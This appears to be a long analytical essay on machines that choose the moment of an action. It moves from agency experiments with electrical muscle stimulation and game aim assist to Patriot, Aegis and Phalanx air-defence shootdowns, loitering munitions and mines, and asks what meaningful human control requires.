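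With each step towards automation, the delay seemed longer and the ratings fell. The effect on the estimates was large (partial eta squared of 0.69), although it vanished at the shortest delay. Within each person, longer estimates went with lower ratings, with an average correlation of −0.84. This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because it rests on four points per person, and any two quantities that change steadily over four settings will correlate strongly.

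People often cite the experiment, correctly, as evidence that automation erodes the sense of agency, but it provides little evidence about timing. In three of the four settings the participant pressed the button and so chose the moment, and the sense of agency had already dropped when the software picked only the heading. In the third setting the machine decided what to do and the person decided when, the reverse of the rifle sight. No setting had the person choose the heading and the software choose the moment. In the fourth, the participant lost both control of the timing and the only remaining bodily movement, so the effects of the two losses can't be separated.

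### Muscles that move early

In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) put electrodes on the forearms of 12 people and adjusted a single electrical pulse until it bent the ring finger far enough to tap a touchscreen. Vibrating motors on the arm masked the tingling. Participants had to tap as soon as a target appeared, which took them about 267 ms unaided. On each of 50 trials, the pulse came at a random moment between 200 ms before the target and 400 ms after it, and the participant then rated the tap from 1 to 7.

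When the pulse coincided with the target, give or take 10 ms, the average rating was 1.25. When it came about 300 ms later the average was 6.81, but by then the pulse no longer made anybody faster. In between, the ratings slid. Kasahara and colleagues took the *gain* $g$, the number of milliseconds by which a tap beat the person's usual reaction time, and fitted a curve to felt agency $A$ on a scale from 0 to 1:

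$$A(g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,k(g - g_0)}}, \qquad k = 0.017 \text{ per ms}, \quad g_0 = 77.6 \text{ ms}$$

The paper's headline figure, a gain of 80 ms, comes from $g_0$, the gain at which the curve has, by construction, fallen to one half. The subtitle's claim of faster reactions "Without Compromising Agency" is therefore overstated. The curve gives 0.79 for no gain, 0.62 for 50 ms and 0.20 for 160 ms. The raw ratings are consistent with this, averaging 5.13 for gains of up to 80 ms and 1.89 at 160 ms. One participant's curve reached one half only at 128 ms and dropped steeply there, and this participant reported being confident of every rating. Another participant's curve sloped gently, and that person was often unsure.

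A second experiment, with 12 new people, fixed the pulse at 160 ms after the target. This figure came from subtracting the gain of 80 ms, and the 40 ms that a pulse needs to produce a touch, from a typical reaction time of 280 ms. Kasahara and colleagues compared it with three other arrangements:

- The pulse came at the same moment, but the participant kept the finger relaxed. Agency averaged 1.1.
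- The participant tapped unaided and felt only a tingle. Agency averaged 6.4.
- The pulse came as soon as the target appeared. Agency was no higher than with a relaxed finger.

The pulse at 160 ms scored significantly above the immediate pulse and below the unaided tap. It also sped people up, though probably by less than 80 ms. These volunteers were quicker to begin with, averaging 229 ms, so a tap at about 200 ms would have saved them only about 30 ms. The second experiment is therefore better evidence for the general idea than for the 80 ms figure.

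One participant explained the top ratings by saying "I did not notice that I was moved by the EMS" (electrical muscle stimulation). Another said of a very early pulse that "it moves before I do". Kasahara and colleagues suggest that awareness of an intention takes around 200 ms to form, so people can't tell a pulse that arrives just as they are about to move from their own intention. The results with a relaxed finger support this explanation, since nobody claimed the tap as their own when they had no wish to tap.

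Kasahara and colleagues deliberately gave their participants no choice about whether to tap, so the machine could cause a tap early but never an unwanted one. People will therefore sometimes feel that a movement timed by a machine is their own, provided it carries out what they were about to do and comes only tens of milliseconds before they would have done it. The experiment did not test how it feels when the machine makes a person tap after they have decided not to, which is the case that matters for a marksman whose target has just raised his hands.

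### Plans that wait for a cue

Arguably, the participants had given up the timing before anyone attached an electrode, because they had already agreed to tap when the target appeared. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls a plan tied to a cue an implementation intention. A sprinter waiting for the gun has one, and so does a driver who means to turn left after the petrol station. The cue determines when each of them acts, but it would be odd to say that the sprinter has lost control of the start.

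The pulse from Kasahara's stimulator only carried out a plan slightly faster than the nerves would have, which is a good objection to the idea that control requires a fresh decision at the instant of action. But a sprinter who sees a child on the track can still hold back, whereas the stimulator ran on a clock and would have sent the pulse anyway. Cues already determine when people act all day long, so handing the timing to a machine mainly takes away the chance that something outside the plan will stop the action.

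### Whether binding measures agency

Kasahara and colleagues relied on ratings alone because intentional binding is hard to interpret when a finger moves twice, once by electrical pulse and once voluntarily. Nagai, Matsui and colleagues (2024) worked around this problem in *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*. Their participants held down a switch, released it when they wished, and immediately pressed it again. Releasing the switch could trigger the pulse, so the participant always started the sequence.

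Nagai and colleagues first checked the measure on 48 people, with a tone 250 ms after each press. When people pressed voluntarily, the press seemed 36 ms later and the tone 86 ms earlier than when each occurred alone, so the gap between them felt about 120 ms shorter. When the pulse caused the press, or when people felt only a tingle and nothing moved, the tone still seemed 57 to 72 ms earlier. Most of the binding therefore remained without any voluntary action. Nagai and colleagues base their argument on the shift in the press, which was statistically significant for voluntary presses (p = 0.029) and just missed significance for forced ones (p = 0.0503). This is weak evidence of a difference, because two results on either side of a threshold need not differ from each other. With the spread they report, the difference between these two would pass the usual test only if people's shifts in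 the two conditions correlated at 0.7 or more.

The researchers then tried six pulse timings on 17 other people and found one that preserved the shift in the press. In a third experiment, that timing made people press faster while they kept their sense of agency. This is a partial replication of Kasahara's result by another group, but it relies on a measure whose meaning is in doubt.

The doubt is older than this study. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki and colleagues, 2019) used virtual reality to show binding of the same size when participants did nothing. *Attribution of Intentional Causation Influences the Perception of Observed Movements* reports binding when people only watched somebody else move. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* concludes that the effect of intention, where researchers find one at all, is rather small, and that binding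 probably reflects a belief that one event caused the other. On this view, Haggard's participants showed no binding when their finger twitched because they saw no reason to connect the twitch with the tone.

In *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (2025), a brain–machine interface detected one participant's intention to close a hand and stimulated the muscles to close it, which set off a tone. When the researchers closed the hand at arbitrary times, without the intention, the participant reported the movement as happening about 170 ms later, but the reported time of the tone didn't change. Intention may therefore affect when an action seems to happen, as Nagai and colleagues suppose, but one participant is limited evidence. For judging Berberian's autopilot, it is safer to rely on the ratings and treat the longer perceived intervals as a sign that people saw less of a causal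 link between the button and the result.

### Waiting for the person to start

Newer devices are designed to speed people up without deciding for them. *Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a device with a sensor on the muscle. When the muscle shows the first electrical sign of contracting, the device stimulates it within 0.3 ms. Stimulation contracts a muscle faster than a voluntary effort does, so the movement finishes about 25 ms early. Twelve people tried the device over 1,080 trials that included a choice between pressing on one signal and holding still on another. The device distinguished pressing from not pressing with an F1 score of about 0.95 out of 1 (a measure that combines false alarms and misses), and participants kept their sense of agency.

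So a person who keeps the choice of whether to act gains 25 ms, whereas a device that fires on a timer can speed up the action by any amount. Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025), in *Primed Action*, instead used a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex that was too weak to cause movement. It made reactions faster and preserved more agency than muscle stimulation did. There is also some evidence that the feeling of agency is worth preserving for its own sake. Kasahara, Takada and colleagues (2021), in *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time*, found that people who had trained with agency-preserving stimulation stayed 8.1 ms faster after the electrodes were removed.

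### Instructing a computer

In these experiments the machine moves the person's own body. Didion and colleagues built a small model of a different situation, in which a person approves an action and leaves the rest to software. In the second of their two online experiments, they analysed data from 47 people who played a game with a ghost that moved left or right to win or lose points. In some rounds the player chose the direction by pressing an arrow key, and in others the player pressed the spacebar and the computer chose. After a random delay of 300 to 700 ms, a synthetic voice announced a direction, and after another random delay the ghost moved.

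People underestimated the gap between key and voice by about 42 ms, which Didion and colleagues interpreted as a feeling of agency over the computer's response. They found no such effect for the gap between voice and movement, regardless of who had picked the direction. Their first experiment, which used a more indirect sequence, gave a similar result. When asked directly, however, players who had chosen the direction mostly said they had caused the ghost to move, while those who had only pressed the spacebar mostly said they had not.

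The missing feeling is weak evidence, because the second gap begins with the computer's voice rather than the player's action, and people would be unlikely to bind those two events as they bind their own. The judgements are more interesting. The computer set the delay in both kinds of round, so the players never controlled the exact moment, yet they took responsibility when they had chosen *what* would happen. Over delays of about a second, people seem to regard an act as their own if they chose its content. Didion and colleagues had no condition in which the player also set the delay, and none in which anything could change while the player waited, so their result can't be extended to a wait of hours. They recommend that designers get people to stop and reflect on responsibility instead of trusting them to feel it.

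### Feeling in control and being in control

People can also feel that they control movements they did not make. In *Sense of agency is related to gamma band coupling*, Ritterband-Rosenbaum, Nielsen and Christensen (2014) had 12 people move a cursor with a hand they could not see. When a computer generated the movement on the screen, participants claimed it as their own about half the time. Didion and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Wegner in which someone stood behind the participant and put their own arms through the sleeves of the participant's smock. Participants who heard each movement announced beforehand reported some control over the other person's arms.

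A designer can use this curve to make a person feel more in control. Kasahara and colleagues illustrate it with an earlier device that helps a person catch a falling pen. A sensor on the arm of whoever drops the pen triggers a pulse that closes the catcher's hand 190 ms sooner than it would close unaided. For this gain, the curve predicts a felt agency of 0.18. Kasahara and colleagues also propose delaying the pulse until the last moment the hand can still catch the pen, which would cut the gain to 50 ms and raise the predicted agency to 0.65. The catcher would feel far more in control, but the sensor on the other person's arm would still determine when the hand closes, and the catcher would be no more able to change that than before.

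A weapon maker could tune a sight in the same way, delaying the shot slightly so that it feels like the shooter's own. Such a sight might be more pleasant to use and perhaps easier to learn, but the feeling is not evidence of meaningful human control. It does not show that the shooter could have stopped the shot or that the release condition responds to the right reasons. The absence of the feeling does not show a lack of control either, since a soldier who says that the rifle "just went off" may have had every chance to let go of the trigger.

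### Aim assist and triggerbots

In shooting games, software can help with the direction or the timing of a shot. *Aim assist* adjusts the direction while the player chooses when to fire. Many console games include it because a thumbstick is less precise than a mouse. A *triggerbot* is a cheating program that fires when the player's sight crosses an opponent, so the player aims and the software chooses the moment, as with the TrackingPoint rifle.

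Vicencio-Moreira, Mandryk and colleagues (2014), in *The Effectiveness (or Lack Thereof) of Aim-Assist Techniques*, built a game to test five kinds of aim assist. With one, the sight jumped to the nearest opponent's head when the player pressed a key. The others bent the bullet's path towards a nearby target, widened the area a bullet could hit, slowed the sight as it passed over a target, or dragged the sight towards a target. In a shooting gallery with 12 players and stationary targets, every technique except dragging the sight raised the share of shots that hit.

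In the second study, 16 players played a realistic level, with opponents who shot back and friendly turtles that players had to avoid shooting. Most of the benefit disappeared, and only the jump to the head still raised the share of hits over playing unaided. Players also noticed it more than most of the other aids. In a third study, with 15 players, the researchers removed the turtles, and bent bullets brought more hits, more headshots, faster progress and fewer deaths, without players reliably noticing the help. An aid that works in an empty range may fail once there are things in view that the player doesn't want to hit, which is a reason to be cautious about the test results that makers of rifle sights publish.

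The same researchers later matched 15 pairs of unequal players. With stronger help, the weaker players felt more competent, though part of the skill came from the software. Thirteen of the 15 called the match fair, compared with eight when they played unaided.

A triggerbot supplies a different skill, which is timing the shot. Suppose a player holds the sight still on a doorway while an opponent half a metre wide runs past it at 5 metres a second. The opponent is under the sight for 0.1 s. A player who needs 0.25 s to react can't wait for the opponent to reach the sight, and has to predict when to click. If the player's timing errors have a standard deviation of 50 ms, about two shots in three hit. A program that reacts within a few milliseconds hits every time.

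The player still chooses where to aim and approves, in a general way, the shooting of anyone who appears there. This authorisation is wider than marking one target, because whoever crosses that point first gets shot. In a game, the wider authorisation doesn't wrong the person shot, but other players resent that the cheat wins a contest of timing without timing the shots.

### Valve's rule

Counter-Strike 2 is a team shooting game in which players shoot less accurately while running. Good players therefore tap the opposite direction key to stop abruptly before they fire, and it takes practice to release one key and press the other at the right instant. Some keyboards now do part of this for them with a feature such as Snap Tap, which cancels the first key the moment the player presses the second.

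On 19 August 2024 Valve, which makes Counter-Strike, announced that players it suspected of "automating multiple player actions from a single game input" might be removed from a match, at first only on Valve's own servers. The game also began to ignore any key that a player had set up to issue more than one movement or attack command. Valve wrote that developing one's coordination and reaction time "has always been key to mastering Counter-Strike". *Valve is cracking down on Snap Tap keyboards and more binds* (Valerie, 2024), a Steam forum post, reproduces the announcement.

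The rule defines the player's own act by the number of actions each press produces. One press may produce only one action, so a player who needs two actions in sequence has to time both. A triggerbot clearly breaks the rule because it fires without any press. Aim assist built into a game is allowed because the player still clicks once per shot.

Tanaka and colleagues list e-sports among the earlier uses of muscle stimulation. A player whose finger was pushed by an electrode would make exactly one press for each shot, but the machine would still have supplied the reaction time, so counting presses doesn't quite capture what Valve wants to protect. Valve also accepts some automated timing. Players used to write scripts for throwing a grenade at the top of a jump, and Valve banned the scripts but made the game perform the throw reliably for everybody. What counts as a player's own act in Counter-Strike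 depends on what the contest is supposed to test, which Valve can change, whereas an army can't settle by decree which part of a shot a soldier has to do in person for the shot to be justified.

Tournament organisers also adopted the rule and enforced it strictly. According to GINX TV, HEROIC had a map win in the ESL Pro League overturned because one of its players, René "TeSeS" Madsen, had accidentally used Snap Tap. Madsen had not meant to let the keyboard time any of his actions, but he was the person best placed to know how it was set.

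## Air and missile defence in automatic mode

A captain who switches a ship's air-defence weapon to automatic permits it to fire at any object of a certain type for as long as the mode stays on, which may be a whole watch. This includes missiles that the enemy has not launched yet. A rifle sight, by contrast, times a single shot that a soldier has already begun by pulling the trigger. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, calls autonomy in air defence accepted and uncontroversial, despite accidents that killed friendly forces and civilians. It is accepted mainly because people are often too slow to respond to an attack themselves.

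### How many seconds a crew has

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves, so the curve of the earth may hide it from a ship's radar until it is about 25 km away. It then arrives in about 83 s at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, or in about 28 s at three times that speed.

The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose, for illustration, that the radar takes 6 s to confirm and track the missile, that the ship's interceptor averages 600 m/s, and that the captain wants to destroy the missile at least 5 km away. If the missile flies at $v$ metres per second, the time left for a decision is

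$$T = \frac{25{,}000 - 5{,}000}{v} - \frac{5{,}000}{600} - 6$$

The last row of the table allows for a second interceptor, launched 3 s after the first one misses.

| Illustrative time budget | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile reaches the ship | 83 s | 28 s |
| Missile reaches the 5 km line | 67 s | 22 s |
| Left to decide, one interceptor | 52 s | 8 s |
| Left to decide, with a second try | 35 s | none |

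A practised crew could handle one slow missile by hand. Eight seconds is enough to press a button but hardly enough to check anything first, and if several missiles arrived together, the crew would have to divide those seconds among them. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a US Navy training text, gives similar figures, with anti-ship missiles flying at 0.9 to more than 2 times the speed of sound and less than a minute between detection and engagement.

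The margin is smallest for Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots at whatever gets past the ship's other defences. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles, or 75 a second, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). If it starts to hit at 1.5 km (another illustrative figure), it has 1.7 s to fire at a missile travelling at 900 m/s, enough for about 125 rounds. If it had to wait one second for a sailor to read a prompt and press a button, it would fire 75 fewer.

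### Rules, holds and vetoes

Phalanx has two main modes. In automatic mode, it searches for and tracks objects, evaluates whether they are threats, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed the target. In manual mode, it also searches, tracks and evaluates, but then displays "recommend fire" and the operator fires. An operator can also override the gun and make it disengage. The training text lists fast, low-flying aircraft as well as missiles among the gun's automatic targets, so an object it classifies as a threat may have people inside.

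Aegis, the combat system on many larger American warships, lets the crew choose more finely what to automate. Its radar can track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). The crew enters rules, which the Navy calls doctrines, and switches them on separately or together. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the main ones:

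- Identification doctrine labels an object friend, unknown or hostile from its position, speed, course and reply to a coded radio query.
- Drop-Track doctrine removes objects from the display if they look like false returns, such as bad weather.
- Auto SM doctrine picks out threatening targets and tells the crew, who must then order the shot.
- Auto-Special doctrine fires at any threat that meets the preset limits, unless a person halts the engagement.

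The machine chooses the moment of firing only under Auto-Special. But the other rules affect what a person knows when choosing that moment, since an officer can't consider a contact that the software has removed from the screen.

A crew can restrain an automatic weapon with a *veto*, where the weapon fires unless somebody stops it, or with a *hold*, where it does not fire until somebody lifts the hold. The American cruiser *Vincennes* used a hold in July 1988, keeping its one working Phalanx gun in automatic mode with "hold fire" on. A hold protects better than a veto against an inattentive operator, but the weapon may fire as soon as the hold is lifted, as happened to an American battalion in Iraq.

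### The Tornado

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles from the ground. In semi-automatic mode a person must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person intervenes. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of work with such systems as an engineering psychologist. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flies there, and a mistaken shot would have been a minor concern in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where airliners and friendly jets also fly.

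On the night of 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent a coded IFF (identification friend or foe) query, received no reply, and fired, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the crew had about one minute to decide and had followed their rules for self-defence.

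The classification was wrong for several reasons. Patriot's computer tested for anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, instead of those Iraq was known to have, and the test was broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's IFF transponder had probably lost power without warning its crew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Some of its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it depended on a neighbouring battery's radio to learn what else was in the air. American investigators stressed the transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), the British minister who reported to parliament, also blamed the broad test and rules of engagement that were not robust enough.

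These are failures of identification, and it is unclear whether a machine timed the shot. The British inquiry says the crew launched the missile, and CSET notes that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed the engagement in semi-automatic mode. Timing still mattered. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

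A weapon that fires as soon as its test comes out positive can shoot at a friendly aircraft that resembles a missile only for a moment. Designers could rule out brief resemblances by requiring the match to last 15 s before firing, but a real missile at 900 m/s would come 13.5 km closer in that time.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, American commanders wanted a second check before each shot. According to Hawley, crews left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which kept them from firing. Then, in April, electromagnetic interference made the radar report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare to fire, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired. Its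 interceptor searched for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

Central Command's account is slightly different. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 *Washington Post* report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew they had engaged a jet, since they were shooting at a track that matched no real object.

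Identification failed here too, but so did control over timing. The director had not chosen the moment or knowingly authorised a shot. An order to prepare became an authorisation to fire, leaving no time to reconsider before the launch. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, tracing is doubtful because the person whose order caused the launch did not understand what the system would do with it. Better control over timing might not have saved the pilot, however. If everyone believed the missile was real, a deliberate order to fire would probably have followed within seconds, unless the false track had vanished first.

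A Patriot operator can abort an interceptor in flight, so the decision to fire becomes irreversible only some time after launch. An Army board recommended a reprimand for a tactical director who failed to terminate an engagement. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted. The crews had acted as they were trained, and the board knew which evidence mattered only in hindsight.

### What the Army changed

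In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air-defence branch, asked how to make crews vigilant at the right time. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Vane also worried about "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. The Army had encouraged that trust. CSET cites Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default, and a later official review that criticised training for teaching "rote drills". Hawley had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper against relying on the automatic mode. A member of the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

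The Air Force first responded to the F/A-18 shootdown by barring Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its approval for each shot. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to wait for approval. Patriot units made no further launches in the campaign, and luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

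The Army also added oversight to engagement decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, where soldiers now learn to question the system's classifications. But it lengthened the training only slightly, and crews still moved on before they became proficient. Similar mistakes kept occurring in tests, particularly when events did not go as planned. Britain focused on the aircraft, ordering an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a change to the Tornado so that its cockpit warning would show every kind of IFF failure.

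### A captain who waited

On 3 July 1988, USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but its captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire and turned the firing key himself.

The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the seven minutes between detection and decision. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from an airfield that the military also used. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard at 30 knots to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell from the desks. An operator picked up a single IFF signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may have come from another aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left the equipment pointed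 at the airfield instead of following the airliner. From then on, most of the team thought the contact was an F-14.

Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. It kept coming and did not answer radio warnings, and his air-warfare officer asked to engage. Rogers held back because the ship had not detected the radar emissions an attacking fighter might give off. At the airliner's speed, the next 10 miles took about a minute and a half. During that time a petty officer began to report that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. It was actually climbing, as the petty officer's own display would have shown. The air-warfare officer passed the report on without checking the display in front of him, and Rogers fired when the aircraft was about nine miles away.

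Two medical officers suggested that "scenario fulfillment" explained the error, meaning that the petty officer was sure an attack was under way and his mind rejected data that did not fit. The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the error mattered. General George Crist thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe doubted that one piece of information would have settled the question, given how little time remained.

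According to the investigation, Aegis collected accurate data on the aircraft's height, course and IFF, but it was never meant to identify types of aircraft. CSET therefore overstates what the system did when it says that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Aegis also presented the data poorly. The large screens Rogers watched could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended changing the displays. *Machine Failing* (2024) likewise traces both this disaster and the Patriot shootdowns to flaws in how the armed forces acquire systems and develop software.

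The *Vincennes* case is strong evidence that letting a person choose the moment is not enough. Rogers had the discretion that an automatic mode removes, and he used it to wait, but the information he received while waiting was worse. A similar delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because better information would have arrived within the next minute. Human timing is a safeguard only if the person receives information during the wait that can correct the first mistake.

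An automatic mode would not necessarily have done better. It would have spared the airliner if its rule for firing required a descent or a military IFF code at that moment, but it would have shot the airliner down a minute and a half sooner if the rule was to fire at any unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and came within 20 miles.

### Is a veto of a few seconds control?

Deveraux quotes the critics Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, who argue that the speed of such systems "will often render a potential appropriate human intervention impossible". Hawley reaches a similar conclusion from experience. People are bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in within seconds, and Hawley considers an automatic system with a poorly trained crew to be effectively fully automatic. Hawley adds that the official requirement for "positive human control" has sometimes meant little more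 than "a warm body" at the console.

Giving the operator more time helps only if the operator can tell correct engagements from mistaken ones. Suppose operators stop half of all mistaken engagements but also 2% of correct ones. Over open ocean, perhaps one engagement in 100 is a mistake. Out of 1,000 engagements, the operators would then prevent 5 mistaken ones and let 20 real missiles through. Mistakes may be more common in a crowded sky. Hawley counts 2 friendly aircraft among 11 Patriot engagements in 2003. At that rate, the same operators would prevent 91 mistaken engagements and let 16 missiles through. Eleven engagements is a tiny sample, and the other figures are invented. Still, they suggest that a veto may be close to useless for a ship alone at sea and well worth having beside a busy air base.

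Deveraux largely accepts that people can do little once the weapon is active, and looks for control in their earlier decisions about the limits on what it may engage, where to put it and when to switch it on. This is surely right for a missile that arrives in 28 s, since no later decision could make much difference. It also fits the tracking condition, which does not require a person to act at the last moment.

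But the reply also makes human control depend entirely on those earlier decisions, and in 2003 all of them went wrong. The limits covered missiles that Iraq did not have. Planners wrote the procedures for returning aircraft without accounting for the Patriot batteries' positions and arcs of fire. The tactical director activated the launchers without realising it. Deveraux also argues that humans are always in control of autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and choose when and where to use them. This argument is too broad because, as Article 36 noted, humans set parameters for every weapon.

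Anyone who relies on setting the rules, choosing the place and activating the mode for human control should at least be able to say what else will fly through the area while the mode is on, and what the system will do if one of those aircraft has a broken transponder. The mode should be switched off when either answer changes.

### Intercepting a rocket and striking its launcher

In 2019, the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) gave delegates in Geneva a comparison of two systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. One intercepts incoming munitions, and the other also strikes back at the place they came from. iPRAW thought that good design and continued supervision could provide meaningful human control over the interception. The counterattack also requires someone to understand the situation at the source of the fire and make a legal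 judgement before using force there.

A release condition that works well for intercepting a rocket leaves out most of what matters for a counterattack on the launch site. A rocket in flight has no civilians on board, but the launch site may be a schoolyard, and the people who launched the rocket may have left or surrendered. Tracing the rocket's path back by radar gives the location of the site but none of this information.

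Urgency is also a weaker excuse for automating the strike on the launcher. The interceptor has to reach the rocket before it lands, while the strike has no such deadline. There is a military reason to hurry, since the launcher may drive off or fire again, but there are usually a few minutes for a person to look at a picture of the site. A system that puts both responses under one automatic mode would time the strike by a deadline that applies only to the interception.

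The shootdowns of 2003 and 1988 complicate iPRAW's first case, which assumes that the incoming object is a munition. The Patriot crews in 2003 believed the same about the aircraft they shot down. Where aircraft carrying people use the same sky, interception also requires an understanding of the situation. iPRAW makes the related point that limits on where and for how long a weapon operates can contain the harm from a mistake but do not make the system itself more predictable.

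### Drones

Automatic defence has kept spreading. Writing for the US Navy in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, Kunstmann (2025) says close-in weapons exist to provide "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". The Navy has adapted Phalanx to shoot down rockets and mortar shells on land, to direct a short-range missile launcher, and to carry lasers. Nineteen countries now own Patriot, and Deveraux repeats its maker's figure of more than 250 combat engagements.

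The current version of Phalanx can also engage drones and small boats, with the help of a camera. The argument from reaction time needs some adjustment for drones. A small drone that flies at 20 m/s and comes into view 2 km away takes 100 s to arrive, longer than the slow missile in the earlier calculation. One person can deal with it, and armies issue soldiers with rifle sights for this purpose. But if 50 such drones arrive together, a single operator has 2 s for each. Despite the criticism of Patriot, Hawley accepts a high degree of automation against a saturation attack by ballistic missiles, because operators who insisted on approving every shot would be overwhelmed, and the same reasoning can apply to a drone swarm.

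A swarm would justify automatic fire only while it lasts. A battery that meets one drone on most nights and 50 on a few could require human approval on the quiet nights and switch to automatic mode when the number of targets passes a limit, provided the crew know which mode it is in. Deveraux imagines going further, with a "drone bubble" of cheap defensive drones that travels with ground troops, though no army is known to use one. The bubble would move automatic mode from a fixed site, where planners can map the air routes in advance, to wherever the troops are.

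## Weapons launched before the moment of the strike is known

An air-defence crew stays beside the weapon it has switched on. Other weapons leave the people who launch them and strike seconds, hours or years later, when they arrive or when a sensor detects something that matches the target description. Whoever launched the weapon judged beforehand that the strike would be right, and the longer the weapon flies or waits, the older that judgement is by the time of the strike.

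For human control, how long a weapon waits before striking matters less than its *blind interval*, the time before impact in which nobody can both see what is happening at the target and call off the strike. A drone that circles for three hours has a blind interval of only a few seconds if an operator watches through its camera and can turn it away until just before impact. A missile without a radio link has a blind interval at least as long as its flight.

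### Homing missiles

To fire a Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, the gunner points its infrared seeker at a particular tank and waits for it to lock on. After launch the missile steers itself and the gunner can run for cover, which is why soldiers call such weapons "fire and forget". The strike comes when the missile reaches the tank, and nobody can call it off after launch, but the flight usually lasts well under half a minute.

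A crew may launch a long-range anti-ship missile before its seeker can detect any ship. They give it a position, and the missile flies there, switches on its radar and attacks a ship that it finds. Suppose it flies 100 km at 250 m/s. That takes 400 s, in which a warship at 30 knots can move 6.2 km in any direction, so the seeker has to search a circle of about 120 km². If there is on average one merchant ship per 1,000 km² of sea, the chance that at least one is inside the circle is 11%. Firing from half the distance halves the flight time, which cuts the circle's area to a quarter and the chance to 3%.

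The missile selects a radar echo as its target, and the longer the flight, the less certain it is that the echo comes from the ship the crew chose. Crews can redirect or abort some newer missiles over a data link.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

The pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine sees the target through the drone's camera, but jamming or a hill often cuts the link in the last few hundred metres. Some drones therefore carry image-tracking software. The pilot puts a box around a vehicle, and the software keeps the drone flying towards whatever is in the box. If the pilot locks on from 500 m away and the drone flies at 25 m/s, it arrives 20 s later.

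The pilot can still call off the attack while the link holds. The software is meant for when the link fails, so the pilot tends to lose the ability to cancel just as the machine takes over. The tracker follows a pattern in the image, and it would keep following that pattern even if the crew had climbed out of the vehicle to surrender.

### Loitering munitions

The Harpy, built by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a drone with a warhead that can circle over an area for hours, searching for radar signals. When it detects a signal of a kind it has been programmed to attack, it dives on the source. Its users choose the area and the kinds of radar, but not which radar it hits or when. If the radar goes silent, the Harpy can break off the attack and resume its search, but nobody can make it break off if, for example, a bus stops beside the radar.

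The Harop, from the same company as the Harpy, adds a camera and a data link. An operator uses the camera to pick the target, and can abort the dive and send the drone back to circling. Both weapons may wait for hours, but the Harop's blind interval lasts seconds as long as the link works, while the Harpy's can last the whole flight.

The long wait can serve a military purpose. An enemy who suspects that a Harpy is overhead may keep the radars switched off, which also helps an attacker whose aircraft are about to fly past. But once those aircraft have gone home, much of the reason for launching the Harpy no longer applies, even if it is still circling.

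The law treats these weapons differently from the earlier ones. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) dated December 2025, defines an autonomous weapon much as the Pentagon does. It adds that a sensor triggers the strike by matching something to a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. Locking on to a target that a person has already defined does not make a weapon autonomous. By this test the Harpy is autonomous, while the Javelin and the Ukrainian drone that follows a box are not, although the judgement behind all three can go out of date.

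### Mines

A mine can lie in place for decades before it explodes, and the person who lays it doesn't know when that will happen. That person chooses the place and the trigger, usually a weight or a magnetic disturbance. After that, the only way to call off the attack is to go back and remove the mine. The ICRC calls victim-activated mines rudimentary autonomous weapons, and Article 36 likewise said that mines fit the Geneva group's 2024 draft description of autonomous weapons.

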